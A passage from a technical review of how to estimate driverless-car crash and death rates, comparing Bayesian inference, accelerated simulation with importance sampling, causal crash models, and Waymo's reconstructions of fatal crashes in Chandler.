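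*Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), a talk to safety engineers, argues that expanding deployment because nothing has gone wrong yet exposes other road users to undue risk. It objects to releasing software updates in phases for the same reason, and proposes basing each expansion on the safety case instead. The calculation does limit the risk, but only if the starting belief is sound; if that belief is too optimistic, the public discovers the error through a crash.

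### Logs that leave out the type of failure

An assessor can also go wrong by using records with too little detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or steps in to stop it. The monitor can fail by stepping in when there is no danger (a false positive) or by allowing something dangerous (a false negative). Some logs record that the monitor failed but not which type of failure occurred.

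As long as the monitor has never failed, it makes no difference that the assessor isn't told whether failures are false negatives or false positives. But suppose the first failure is a false negative. The assessor's stated beliefs may allow for a good monitor that rarely fails and practically never gives a false negative. This failure would be nearly impossible for such a monitor, so it is strong evidence that the monitor is bad. An assessor who sees only "one failure" has no reason to draw that conclusion and ends up more confident in the monitor than one who knows the failure was a false negative.

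If the assessor has set a floor only on the total failure rate, then after one failure of known type, no amount of failure-free operation can restore 95% confidence. An assessor whose log omits the type would conclude that a finite amount is enough. If the assessor has set a separate floor for each type, confidence can be restored, but this can take about a thousand times as much failure-free operation as an assessor who doesn't know the type would calculate. Both calculations use the least favourable prior, so they look equally cautious.

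For incomplete logs, Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every possible mix of failure types and keeping the lowest confidence. After two failures, the possible mixes are two false positives, two false negatives, or one of each. This restores the guarantee, but the log may well support no confidence at all.

These results come from extreme priors that few people would hold, and they concern one component, not deaths per mile. The independence assumption may also be wrong, since a monitor can go a long time without failing just because conditions stay easy. Still, recording the type of each failure is much cheaper than driving the extra miles.

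### Whether anybody can justify the starting belief

The main objection to CBI is that nobody can justify θ. A critic could fairly say that most of the proof comes from θ rather than from the road test. In the 69-million-mile example, the assessor is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, and the road test only raises confidence in the much weaker claim that they are no worse. If θ were 0.95, no road test would be needed.

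Strigini (2025) shows how much a small doubt can raise the estimated risk. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the chance of a mishap per mission is one in 10 million, but thinks it could be one in 100 if that claim is wrong. The overall chance is then about one in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% doubt. If other evidence establishes a backup claim, that the chance is no worse than one in 10,000 even if the main claim is wrong, the overall chance drops to about one in 100,000.

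Defenders of CBI reply that every method relies on some starting belief, and they at least make theirs explicit. A company that puts a car on a public road must already think it reasonably safe. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on how often similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be as safe as intended. Salako and Muhammad add that assessors can use formal methods to turn expert judgement into probabilities, as American nuclear regulators have done, and should check whether the conclusion holds for other plausible values.

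The belief can also be much more modest than the one in the published example. In the first table above, replacing "a hundred times safer" with "80% safer" raises the requirement only from 69 to 86 million miles. The assessor's confidence in the belief, θ, matters more than how ambitious the belief is. When θ is 0.5, CBI requires about as many miles as RAND's method even with the most ambitious goal, so it reduces the requirement only if the assessor can justify a confidence above 0.5.

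It is doubtful that anyone can yet justify a value for θ from evidence gathered before release. Few driverless systems have been on the road long enough to provide the necessary history. Expensive checks have also missed serious faults elsewhere. For example, Bishop and colleagues recall that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly. A simple safety monitor is easier to verify than the driving software, but they doubt that a simple one could handle everything that happens on public roads. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote template safety arguments for autonomous systems, call the conversion of evidence and doubts into a confidence figure "very much a research topic". One of CBI's developers accepted, in an *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* discussion on an engineers' mailing list, that confidence after safe driving depends heavily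 on confidence beforehand.

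## Estimating rare crashes in simulation

Assessors who need evidence of safety before release can test the driving software in simulation, where crashes hurt nobody and many copies can drive at once. But a simulator that accurately reproduces ordinary traffic also reproduces how rarely people crash in it. If the software's death rate is close to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would therefore take 8.8 billion simulated miles, the same distance as on the road. Simulated miles cost less than real ones, but they still take computing time because the driving software has to process every second of them. In a University of Michigan assessment described below, about 3,500 laps of a simulated test track took 936 hours on several cloud servers.

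### Making danger more common

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more frequent than in real traffic and then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of a particular stretch of traffic x in the real world, and q(x) its probability in the altered simulation. Each run gets a weight, known as the likelihood ratio:

W(x) = p(x) / q(x)

The estimated probability of a failure is then

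estimate = (sum of the weights of the runs that failed) / (number of runs)

A crash that the simulator produces 1,000 times too often therefore counts as a thousandth of a crash. On average, the estimate equals the result of plain simulation, as long as q(x) is above zero wherever a failure could happen.

Suppose a car has a 1 in a million chance of failing in each run. Estimating that chance to within 20% again takes about 96 failures, so plain simulation needs 96 million runs. If the altered simulation produces the failure once in 100 runs, about 9,600 runs are enough. Each failure then has a weight of 1/10,000, and adding the 96 weights and dividing by 9,600 runs gives the correct chance of 1 in a million.

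The number of runs for this precision is, in general,

n = (1.96 / 0.2)² × V

where V is the variance of a single run's result divided by the square of the true probability. V is about a million for plain simulation and about 100 in the altered one. It is low when failures are common in the altered simulation and all have similar weights. The ideal q would produce nothing but failures, in their natural proportions, and a single run would then give the exact answer. Nobody can build it without already knowing the answer. As Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, producing more failures does not by itself improve the estimate, because a few failures with huge weights can make it worse than plain simulation.

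### Failures that the sampling misses

Now suppose the same car has a second kind of failure, with a probability of 5 in a million, which the altered simulation never produces. The true total is 6 in a million, but the estimate stays at 1 in a million, one sixth of the true value. The estimate still looks precise because the reported interval depends only on the failures that the simulation produced.

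Giving the second failure a tiny chance of appearing satisfies the mathematical condition but hardly helps. If it appears once in a billion runs, its weight is 5,000, and 9,600 runs have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including it. If it does appear, the estimate jumps to about 50%. Almost every experiment therefore gives a wrong estimate, even though the average over all possible experiments is correct. Running a tenth of the simulations in ordinary traffic would prevent the jump, since no weight could then exceed 10. But those 960 ordinary runs would have only a 0.5% chance of including the second failure.

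Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, proved that this can happen without any warning in the results. In one of their examples, failures occurred in two separate regions, and a common method that adapts its sampling found only one. Its estimate was about 50% too low, while its apparent relative error was mostly below 5%. A second popular method gave an estimate 30% to 40% too low. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a similar problem with three regions, where a standard sampler missed the third. The paper proposes sampling more widely, which makes finding the third region more likely but not certain.

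The same thing happens with simulated cars. Because test designers can't see inside the real software, they usually use a stand-in for the car, called a surrogate model, to decide which situations are dangerous. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) built overtaking tests around a surrogate that drove more cautiously than the car they were testing. The tests rarely included situations that were safe for the surrogate but dangerous for the car, and the estimate never reached the true crash rate. Combining three surrogates with different driving styles corrected the estimate for all three cars they tried. The combined tests needed 27 to 46 times fewer runs than plain simulation, a much smaller reduction than the 10,000 times in the example above.

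Yang and colleagues could tell that the estimate was wrong only because they had also run the plain simulation. An assessor who uses importance sampling because plain simulation is too slow cannot make that comparison.

### Aiming for a safe upper bound

Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation (Deep-PrAE), a method from Arief and colleagues, estimates an upper limit that the true probability of failure is very unlikely to exceed, rather than the exact probability. It first runs simulations with any sampler and labels each one as a failure or not. It then trains a neural network to separate the two groups, and shifts the boundary until the "safe" side contains only situations no more extreme than ones the car has survived, counting everything else as a possible failure.

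The method next searches this enlarged failure region for its dominating points, the most likely failures in each part, and samples around all of them. Since the region includes every real failure, its probability is an upper bound on the car's probability of failure. The bound still holds if the neural network is poor, but it is looser. In the example of the two failures, the method might give an upper bound of 20 in a million, where ordinary importance sampling gave an estimate of 1 in a million.

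This guarantee assumes orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if a situation causes a failure, every more extreme version of it does too. That is plausible when one car follows another, because harder braking by the car in front is more dangerous. But the software might react correctly when the car in front brakes sharply and fail to react when it slows gently. The method would then label the gentle case safe because the following car had avoided a crash in the sharp one. The search for dominating points also assumes that the random inputs follow a normal distribution, or one with similarly thin tails.

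Arief and colleagues tested Deep-PrAE on a simple program that made a car follow a human-driven vehicle, which changed its acceleration every four seconds for a minute. Plain simulation produced no crashes in 10,000 runs. They calculated that Deep-PrAE could check whether the crash probability was below 1 in 100 million in about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain simulation. The test described the lead vehicle's behaviour with 15 random numbers, far fewer than a drive through a city would need.

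### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, explain why city driving is so much harder. Under the well-known "curse of dimensionality", the amount of data needed to cover the possibilities can grow exponentially as a problem gains variables. Liu and Feng add a separate curse of rarity, in which nearly all the data contain no information about the event of interest. Driving has both problems, and each interferes with the usual solution to the other.

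Importance sampling handles rare events, but it works poorly with many variables because each run's weight is the product of the ratios for every decision that every other road user makes. Suppose each altered decision has a ratio of 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability. The ratio averages 1, as it should, but its square averages 1.25. The average squared weight is about 2 after three altered decisions and about 5 billion after 100, so the variance is enormous. For this reason, most earlier tests covered only short scenes with few vehicles.

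Deep learning handles many variables well but learns poorly from rare events. Training improves a neural network by estimating which small changes to its settings would raise its score, and uneventful driving adds only noise to that estimate. Under a simplifying assumption, Liu and Feng proved that if only one sample in a million matters, training on every sample makes the variance of the estimate at least a million times higher than training on only those that matter. The samples that matter must include near misses as well as crashes, because the network has to learn what distinguishes the two.

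### Training traffic to attack

Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), turned this idea into a test. Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error, with a reward for good results. Their dense version deletes every moment at which no crash is possible within about a second, joins up the rest and trains only on those. In a first trial, the network controlled the eight vehicles nearest the car and received a reward for making it crash. The deletions removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network learned to cause crashes, in one case by boxing the car in with three vehicles, while an ordinary version trained on all the data learned nothing.

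The main method limits how far the simulation departs from natural driving, because causing as many crashes as possible would give a poor estimate of how often they happen. At each critical moment, the software picks the vehicle that poses the greatest threat, and the network sets only the probability that this vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre. All other vehicles drive naturally, so only a few decisions affect the weight. During training, each crash carries a penalty that grows with its weight, so the network scores best by causing more of the crashes that are most likely in natural traffic.

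When the network learned from traffic it controlled, the finished test underestimated the crash rate. Feng and colleagues avoided this by using a fixed rule to collect the training examples.

The table shows how many tests they needed to estimate a crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Plain testing | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
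| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway track, virtual traffic | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track, virtual traffic | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

To validate the method, the researchers compared 234 million plain simulations of the 400-metre highway with 3.15 million runs in trained traffic. The car crashed in 0.3% of the runs in trained traffic, about 20,000 times as often as in plain simulation. After weighting, the crash rates, mix of crash types, impact speeds and near misses all agreed.

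This is good evidence, but the published rates imply that the plain simulations contained only about 37 crashes. A count of 37 has an error of about 27% at 90% confidence, so the comparison could rule out a sixfold error but not a 20% error. The counts for each type of crash are even less precise.

The speed-ups on real tracks are less certain, because nobody could drive a real car through 25 million plain tests to check them. A short series of tests is also more likely to miss some kinds of failure. A kind that appears in 1% of tests has a 31% chance of not appearing in any of 117 tests.

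### The Michigan assessment of Autoware

Several of the same researchers have since built a test that an outside body could apply to any driverless car without seeing its software. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) described the design in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. In *Part II* they applied it to Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system widely used in research.

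The first half is the Behavioral Competency Test, which resembles a driving exam. It covers 14 skills, such as responding to a vehicle that cuts in or turning left across traffic. For each skill, the team used data on human drivers to grade possible situations by how hard the car would have to brake. They excluded the trivial and impossible situations and sampled most densely from the hardest of the rest. The team tested Autoware on 783 cases, running each three times, and a single collision meant failing that skill.

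It passed 6 of the 14. It handled traffic lights, cut-ins and pedestrians at crosswalks without a collision, often by being very cautious. It collided in 79% of cases where a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, and in 71% where an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane. It also failed on unprotected left turns, where it collided in under 3% of cases.

A pass is supposed to establish the skill with 95% confidence. That figure depends on the assumption that a car that survives one case will survive similar ones, which the second half of the assessment gives reason to doubt. In that half, Autoware got stuck in a small roundabout only when another vehicle entered at one particular relative position, a fault that a grid of test cases could easily miss.

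The second half, the Driving Intelligence Test, estimates a crash rate. Autoware drove laps of a simulated Mcity, the university's test track, which has six intersections with traffic lights and three roundabouts. Most vehicles drove naturally, but importance sampling made the most threatening one more likely to do something dangerous. Over about 3,500 laps, the estimated rate was 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about a thousand times the team's figure of 3.00 per million miles for human drivers in Michigan.

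The simulated crashes include bumps at under 5 mph, which human drivers often don't report, so the true gap is probably smaller. It is still far too large for reporting differences to explain. The laps also showed that Autoware tended not to yield to aggressive drivers when it had the right of way, and that it stopped in an intersection for a vehicle facing a red light because its predictions ignored traffic signals. The developers fixed the roundabout fault after the team reported it.

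Autoware crashed so often that it barely tested the method's main advantage. At 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, plain simulation would produce 96 crashes in about 32,000 miles. A car as safe as a human driver would need 32 million miles to crash that many times, so a reviewer would have to rely on the weights for such a car.

An earlier result from Mcity was also very different. The 21 million plain tests listed for the urban track in Feng and colleagues' table imply about one crash per 700,000 tests for a car running Autoware. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the software, traffic and test length may all have differed. But such a large gap suggests that a simulated crash rate can depend as much on the set-up as on the car.

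Liu and colleagues also tested two real cars on a track. A Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving passed all ten test cases, which used two robotic platforms, one carrying a dummy car and the other a dummy child. Even if those ten cases had been a random sample, the failure rate could still have been as high as 26%. A Lincoln running Autoware drove real laps among virtual vehicles and had several kinds of virtual crash, as in the simulation, but the team did not estimate a crash rate. They present the track work as showing that the tests are feasible, not as a full assessment of either car.

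### Finding failures without knowing how often they happen

The roundabout fault was worth finding whatever its probability, because engineers could fix it. Searching for individual failures is called falsification, and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) distinguishes it from estimating the probability of failure. A falsification tool can use any method that makes the car fail. But the number of crashes it finds depends on how hard it searches, and if it finds none, it may have searched in the wrong places.

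*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a test on a commercial self-driving truck system in which two search methods found failures and plain simulation found none. One method, adaptive stress testing, needed very few runs, but the failures it found could all follow a single pattern. Those failures are enough for an engineer to start a repair, but they would give a badly incomplete estimate of risk, for the same reason as in the example of the two failures.

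Counting failures can mislead in the other direction too. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of scenarios in which only four were distinct. The other 48 repeated those four with changes to objects that didn't affect how the car drove. The paper also criticises studies that publish failure rates without evidence that the rates reflect real driving, and tests in which other vehicles behave so aggressively that no car could reasonably cope.

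Some methods try both to find failures and to estimate how often they happen. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) treats the environment as an opponent that looks for rare but possible failures rather than the worst imaginable case. The method tracks the natural probability of each move, so the failures it finds can also help estimate the failure rate. In a small grid world with a true failure rate of about 4 in 1,000, this took 552 episodes instead of 19,306.

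### Whether the simulated road resembles the real one

An unbiased importance-sampling estimate has the same average as one from plain simulation, but both may differ from the crash rate on real roads. If real drivers cut in dangerously twice as often as simulated ones, the estimated rate of cut-in crashes will be half the true rate, however many runs there are.

How often people do such things is also hard to measure, because they do them rarely. If human drivers make a certain dangerous manoeuvre once per million miles, researchers need to observe about 96 million miles of traffic to estimate its rate to within 20%. This is still easier than counting a fleet's deaths, because cameras can record human drivers before anyone releases a driverless car.

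The Michigan team checked their simulated traffic against real crashes. Simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records, and the mix of crash types resembled that of Ann Arbor. In the model, drivers crash because they sometimes fail to notice a nearby vehicle. Liu and colleagues repeatedly adjusted how often this happens until the simulated crashes matched the real ones, so the agreement is weaker evidence for the model than it looks. It would be more convincing if they had tuned the model in one city and then predicted the crashes in another.

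The match also covers only human drivers among other human drivers. People may drive differently around a robotaxi, for instance by cutting in more often because they expect it to brake, and a model fitted to human traffic would not reflect that.

Unrealistic impact speeds can also distort estimates of deaths. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) points out that people about to crash usually notice the danger and react, whereas simulated attackers often drive straight into the car. Leaving out last-second braking would make crashes look more violent than they are. The Michigan test records the speed difference at impact, but its highest category starts at 15 mph, which is too broad to distinguish crashes that cause bruises from those that kill.

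Sensors are harder still to simulate. The Michigan team bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave Autoware the exact position of every object, both in simulation and during the laps with virtual traffic. The test therefore left out perception failures, such as not seeing a pedestrian. Autoware's real crash rate could be even worse than the estimate, and the omission would be much more serious for a car that had scored well. Liu and colleagues suggest adding realistic simulated camera and sensor data, which newer systems that go directly from images to steering would need anyway. The simulated images would have to include the glare, dirt and odd shapes that cause real mistakes, as often as they occur on real roads.

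A demanding test of a simulator would be to use it to predict a driverless fleet's crash rate before looking at the fleet's record. Waymo's record of 183 injury crashes would be enough to check such a prediction to within about 15%. The simulator would have to run every version of Waymo's software that drove the miles in that record, so an outside reviewer would need the company's help.

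## Causal models of crashes, and what they save over road testing

Estimating a death rate to within 20% by counting deaths takes about 96 deaths. A causal model can make the estimate with far fewer miles of driving because it divides the path to a death into steps that each happen often enough to measure.

### Dividing a death into commoner steps

Suppose a driverless car gets into a conflict, meaning a situation in which somebody must brake or swerve to avoid a crash, once per 10,000 miles. One conflict in 1,000 ends in a crash, and one crash in 10 kills someone. The death rate is then

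1/10,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1 per 100 million miles

The table shows how much data an analyst would need to estimate each of these invented rates to within 20%.

| Step | Rate | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts per mile | 1 in 10,000 | 1 million road miles |
| Crashes per conflict | 1 in 1,000 | 96,000 simulated conflicts |
| Deaths per crash | 1 in 10 | 860 crash records |

Counting deaths directly would take 9.6 billion miles. The causal estimate is less precise, because the errors in the three rates combine. If they are independent, the total error is √(0.2² + 0.2² + 0.2²), or about 35%. Reducing this error to 20% takes three times as much data, including 2.9 million road miles, which is still about 3,300 times fewer miles than counting deaths would take.

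This saving depends on the model including every important cause of death. Suppose a software fault sometimes steers the car off an empty road, with no conflict beforehand, and this also causes one death per 100 million miles. The true death rate is then twice the estimate, and no amount of data on conflicts would reveal the error. To rule out by driving alone an omitted cause that common, the fleet would need 300 million miles without such a death, slightly more than RAND's original requirement.

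Each rate must also be right for the car in question. Human crash records give the wrong share of deaths if the driverless car has a different mix of crashes, as Waymo's does. The simulated conflicts must be as severe as the ones counted on the road. If all three rates are 30% too low, the estimated death rate is only about a third of the true one. The 35% error covers only chance variation, not mistakes of this kind.

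### Causal graphs and interventions

Multiplying rates does not show what would happen if the car drove differently, for instance by slowing down near parked vans. Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving*, approach such questions with the causal theory of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An analyst first draws a graph with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. For a pedestrian who may be hidden behind a van, the arrows could be:

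- occlusion → speed, because drivers slow down when they cannot see
- occlusion → braking, because they notice the pedestrian late
- speed → braking, because a faster car leaves less time to brake
- speed → crash and braking → crash

Suppose drivers then have these crash rates (the numbers are invented):

| View | Share of encounters | Drivers who go slowly | Crashes per 1,000 if slow | Crashes per 1,000 if fast |
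|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 20% | 90% | 10 | 30 |
| Clear | 80% | 10% | 1 | 3 |

Driving slowly cuts the risk of a crash by two thirds, whether the view is blocked or clear. Yet overall, slow drivers crash in 7.2 of every 1,000 encounters and fast drivers in only 3.7, because most of the slow drivers have a blocked view. An analyst who looked only at speeds and crashes would conclude that slowing down is dangerous.

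Pearl's do-operator describes an intervention. The expression do(slow) means that every car goes slowly whatever the view, which removes the arrow from occlusion to speed. The crash rate after the intervention is

P(crash | do(slow)) = P(crash | slow, blocked) × P(blocked) + P(crash | slow, clear) × P(clear)

This gives 2.8 crashes per 1,000 encounters, compared with 8.4 if every car goes fast. The difference of 5.6 is the average causal effect of speed, which the analyst can calculate without an experiment. The analyst should not adjust for braking as well, because late braking is one of the ways speed causes crashes.

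The answer is reliable only if the graph is right. Each missing arrow is an assumption that one thing has no direct effect on another. If tired drivers go faster and brake later, and nobody recorded who was tired, the formula gives the wrong answer. Comparing a model with data may not expose the mistake. In a small example from Koopmann and colleagues, a model with the wrong causes of heavy rain still matched the frequency of heavy rain exactly. An experiment would be more convincing, but researchers cannot ice a public road to measure the effect on crashes.

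A realistic graph also needs a lot of data. For slippery roads, Koopmann and colleagues found that an analyst would have to adjust for nine variables, including tyre temperature, tyre pressure and planned steering. Dividing each into just three levels gives 19,683 combinations, many of which would rarely appear in recorded driving. Their graph leaves out situations in which another vehicle affects what the car does. They did not finish defining the measure of danger, because that required calibration experiments.

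### Listing the causes of danger

VVM, a German government-funded project with 23 partners according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, tried to find the causes systematically. Its method, criticality analysis, reduces the endless variety of traffic to a finite list of "criticality phenomena", factors associated with danger, such as occlusion. For each one, researchers check the association in data, draw a causal graph and look for a rule that would reduce the danger. One possible rule is that the car should not drive in heavy rain at or below freezing.

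Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *Advances on the Criticality Analysis for Automated Driving Systems*, reviewed the project's progress. Researchers had listed 166 phenomena that matter to human drivers and found 116 of them in a database of German accidents, from which they used 15,417 urban cases. They estimated the risk associated with each phenomenon as

risk = exposure × controllability × severity

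Exposure is how often the phenomenon occurs, controllability is how often it then leads to an accident, and severity is the share of those accidents that are serious or fatal. For occlusion, the estimate was 189 injury accidents per billion kilometres, of which 17% caused at least a serious injury and 0.21% a death.

This resembles the calculation with conflicts, but instead of measuring exposure and controllability separately, the researchers multiplied the overall accident rate by the share of accidents that involved occlusion, about 23%. That share does not show that occlusion causes accidents, because drivers' views may also be blocked in 23% of ordinary driving. In the talk *Criticality Analysis as part of the VVMethods Safety Argumentation*, Neurohr (2021) described a similar share as a "strong indication" that occlusion is relevant. Such a share is a good reason to investigate occlusion,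 but it does not measure occlusion's effect. The typical accident also involved six phenomena, so adding up the risks calculated for each would count the same accident several times.

The method assumes that the number of relevant phenomena is manageable and that all of them will appear in the data as more is collected. Neurohr and colleagues call their evidence for this inconclusive. More than 99% of the accidents involved at least one of the listed phenomena, which is encouraging for human crashes. But records of human accidents do not show when glare would overexpose a car's camera or its software would misclassify an object. Engineers have to study such failures separately for each design. The project also lacked the resources to derive and test safety rules in practice.

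### A model of hazards at intersections

Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, went further towards estimating an accident rate. They described driving with eight states, according to whether the car is fast or slow, at an intersection or between intersections, and braking for a hazard or not. They used recordings of human drivers to estimate the rates at which a car moves from one state to another. Of the 56 possible moves, seven never occurred in the recordings and another four occurred at most four times.

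The recordings could not show how often driverless software would turn a hazard into an accident, so Popov and colleagues tried a range of values. In one test, they assumed that the perception software missed one hazard in 1,000 and that the planning software, which decides how the car responds, never failed if the hazard was detected in time. The chance of a serious accident in 9,100 hours, just over a year of non-stop driving, was about 0.1%. In another test, they assumed perfect perception but a planning failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. The chance of an accident of any severity was then over 3%.

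Popov and colleagues conclude that safety is very sensitive to the planning software. However, the size of the difference depends on the values they chose, and a chance of overlooking each hazard is hard to compare with an hourly failure rate. The model also covers only collisions between four-wheeled vehicles, so it cannot estimate how many pedestrians a car would kill. It treats every accident above 15 metres per second (34 mph) as serious and every slower one as minor.

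Popov and colleagues accept that once a fleet has driven enough to measure its accident rate directly, putting the same data through the model would give a wider uncertainty interval than the direct measurement. The model is more useful for deciding how reliable each component needs to be.

### Replaying fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo has asked the narrower causal question of whether a particular fatal crash would still have happened if its software had replaced one of the human drivers. Answering it requires counterfactual simulation, which replays the crash with only that driver changed.

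*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) started with all 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo runs robotaxis. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the 91 crashes for which the researchers obtained usable material. The firm's experts did not know that the work was for Waymo or what its purpose was.

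The researchers considered only the first two parties to collide in each crash. They excluded those that a Waymo could not replace, such as pedestrians, motorcyclists and heavy trucks, and those on unsuitable roads, including any with a speed limit above 45 mph. This left 72 crashes and 91 drivers to replace. Of these drivers, 52 were initiators, who made the first unexpected move, and 39 were responders, who had to react to it.

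Because a Waymo keeps to the speed limit, it might reach the crash site at a different time from the original driver and miss the other vehicle by luck. So the researchers timed its approach so that the two vehicles would collide if neither reacted. The other driver in the simulation never tried to avoid the crash. The researchers ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

| Waymo's role | Cases | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
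|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

The 100% is less impressive than it sounds because the software avoided these crashes mostly by stopping at red lights, yielding when turning and staying in its lane, and it never needed an emergency manoeuvre. The result for responders is more informative but less certain, with a 95% interval of 66% to 92% if the 39 cases are treated as a random sample.

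In all three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. This fits Waymo's road record since then, in which front-to-rear collisions are now the most common injury crashes. In the four less severe crashes, a vehicle turned left across the Waymo's path. The Waymo's reaction reduced the risk of serious injury only from 48% to 37% in one, but from 11% to 0.7% in another.

### Comparing the car with an attentive driver

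According to the police, many of the drivers in the Chandler crashes were impaired, so doing better than they did is a low standard. In 2022, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo first released *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (published in 2026), which compares the software with a model of a sober driver who is always watching the danger. The model, called NIEON for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict", drives more consistently than any real person.

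NIEON's reaction time depends on the situation. The modelled driver starts with an expectation, for example that an oncoming car will wait before turning, and reacts once there is enough evidence against it. The driver therefore reacts later to a danger that develops gradually than to one that is obvious at once. After reacting, the driver brakes increasingly hard, reaching a maximum of 8.3 metres per second squared in about 0.28 seconds. The researchers also simulated braking with a swerve to either side. They based the reaction times, braking and swerving largely on recordings of real crashes and near misses.

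In 20 of the 39 responder cases, the Waymo avoided the crash without an emergency manoeuvre, and in three it was hit from behind. The researchers compared it with NIEON in the other 16.

| Result in 16 conflicts | Waymo | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Crash prevented | 12 | 10 |
| Crash made less severe | 4 | 5 |
| Crash not made less severe | 0 | 1 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The difference in crashes prevented comes from only two cases. If the Waymo and NIEON were equally good, there would be a one-in-four chance that both cases would favor the Waymo. The difference in injury risk is larger, with 7% of the original risk remaining for the Waymo and 16% for NIEON.

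NIEON also starts each conflict at the Waymo's speed and position, so the comparison covers only the last few seconds, and the human model benefits from the Waymo's careful driving up to that point. A real attentive driver might have approached faster and done worse. Even so, NIEON's 84% shows that much of the improvement over the original drivers came from paying attention, which a sober human can also do.

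### What the past crashes leave out

Both Chandler studies start with human drivers' crashes and leave out the far more numerous conflicts that ended safely. A driverless car might crash in some of those. Suppose human drivers have 1 million conflicts and crash in 1,000 of them. A driverless car that avoids 82% of those crashes still has 180. If it also crashes in one in 1,000 of the conflicts that the humans got through without crashing, that adds 999 crashes, for a total of 1,179. The car would crash more often than the human drivers despite its good result in the simulations.

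The studies also omit crashes that only a machine would cause. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this and say Waymo looks for such crashes with other methods, including hazard analysis and large-scale simulation. Teoh and colleagues' review of crash reports suggests that Waymo's cars sometimes cause crashes on real roads.

The results also depend on Waymo's own simulator, so outsiders cannot easily check them. The simulator reproduced the sensors' typical performance but not its full variation. The simulations left out most of the surrounding traffic, which police reports seldom describe, so other vehicles could not block the Waymo's view as they might have in the real crash. The researchers generally used a single reconstruction of each crash, although small errors in speed or position could change the result. The Waymo avoided some of the crashes only narrowly.

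Simulators that generate video can fail more obviously, by making the crash disappear. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes a test in which reviewers watch generated versions of 100 real collisions, without knowing which model produced them, and record whether the collision still happens. If it doesn't, they note whether the other road user swerved or vanished, the car left its set path, or the scene froze. A developer who counted such cases as successes for the driving software would greatly overstate its safety. Waymo's method in Chandler avoided this problem by fixing the other driver's path.

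### What each method costs

The table compares how much testing it takes to estimate a death rate of 1 per 100 million miles to within 20%. The figures are new calculations. The figure for accelerated simulation uses the test from Liu and colleagues, which multiplies the chance of each predicted collision by 3,000. This calculation is a best case because it assumes that fatal crashes also become 3,000 times as common and all have the same weight.

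| | Road testing | Accelerated simulation | Causal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 9.6 billion road miles | 3.2 million simulated miles | 2.9 million road miles, 288,000 simulated conflicts and 2,600 crash records |
| Road time, RAND's 100 cars | 438 years | None | 48 days |
| Road time, Waymo's recent pace | 47 years | None | 5 days |
| Expert labour | Collecting and grading crash reports | Building realistic traffic and sensors, and checking them against real driving | Finding the causes, reconstructing crashes and justifying each rate |
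| Main assumption | Future driving will resemble past driving | The simulation is realistic and the sampling misses no important kind of failure | The list of causes is complete and every rate is right for this car |

The road times for the causal model do not include expert labour, which could take much longer than the driving. VVM had 23 partners and still did not complete every step of its method. Accelerated simulation also needs recordings of human drivers to make its traffic realistic.

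The cost of the miles depends on when a company drives them. It has to pay a safety driver for every test mile before release, but passengers help to pay for the miles after release.

A causal model can also save work when the software changes. After an update, a company that relies on counting deaths has to start again or mix results from different versions. A company with a causal model can rerun the simulated conflicts and then drive about a million miles, or two days at Waymo's recent pace, to check whether the car now gets into conflicts more often. It may be able to keep its estimate of how many crashes are fatal, unless the update changes the kinds of crash the car has. But if the update introduces a cause of death that the model leaves out, neither the simulations nor the extra miles are likely to reveal it.

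## What scores on driving benchmarks show about safety

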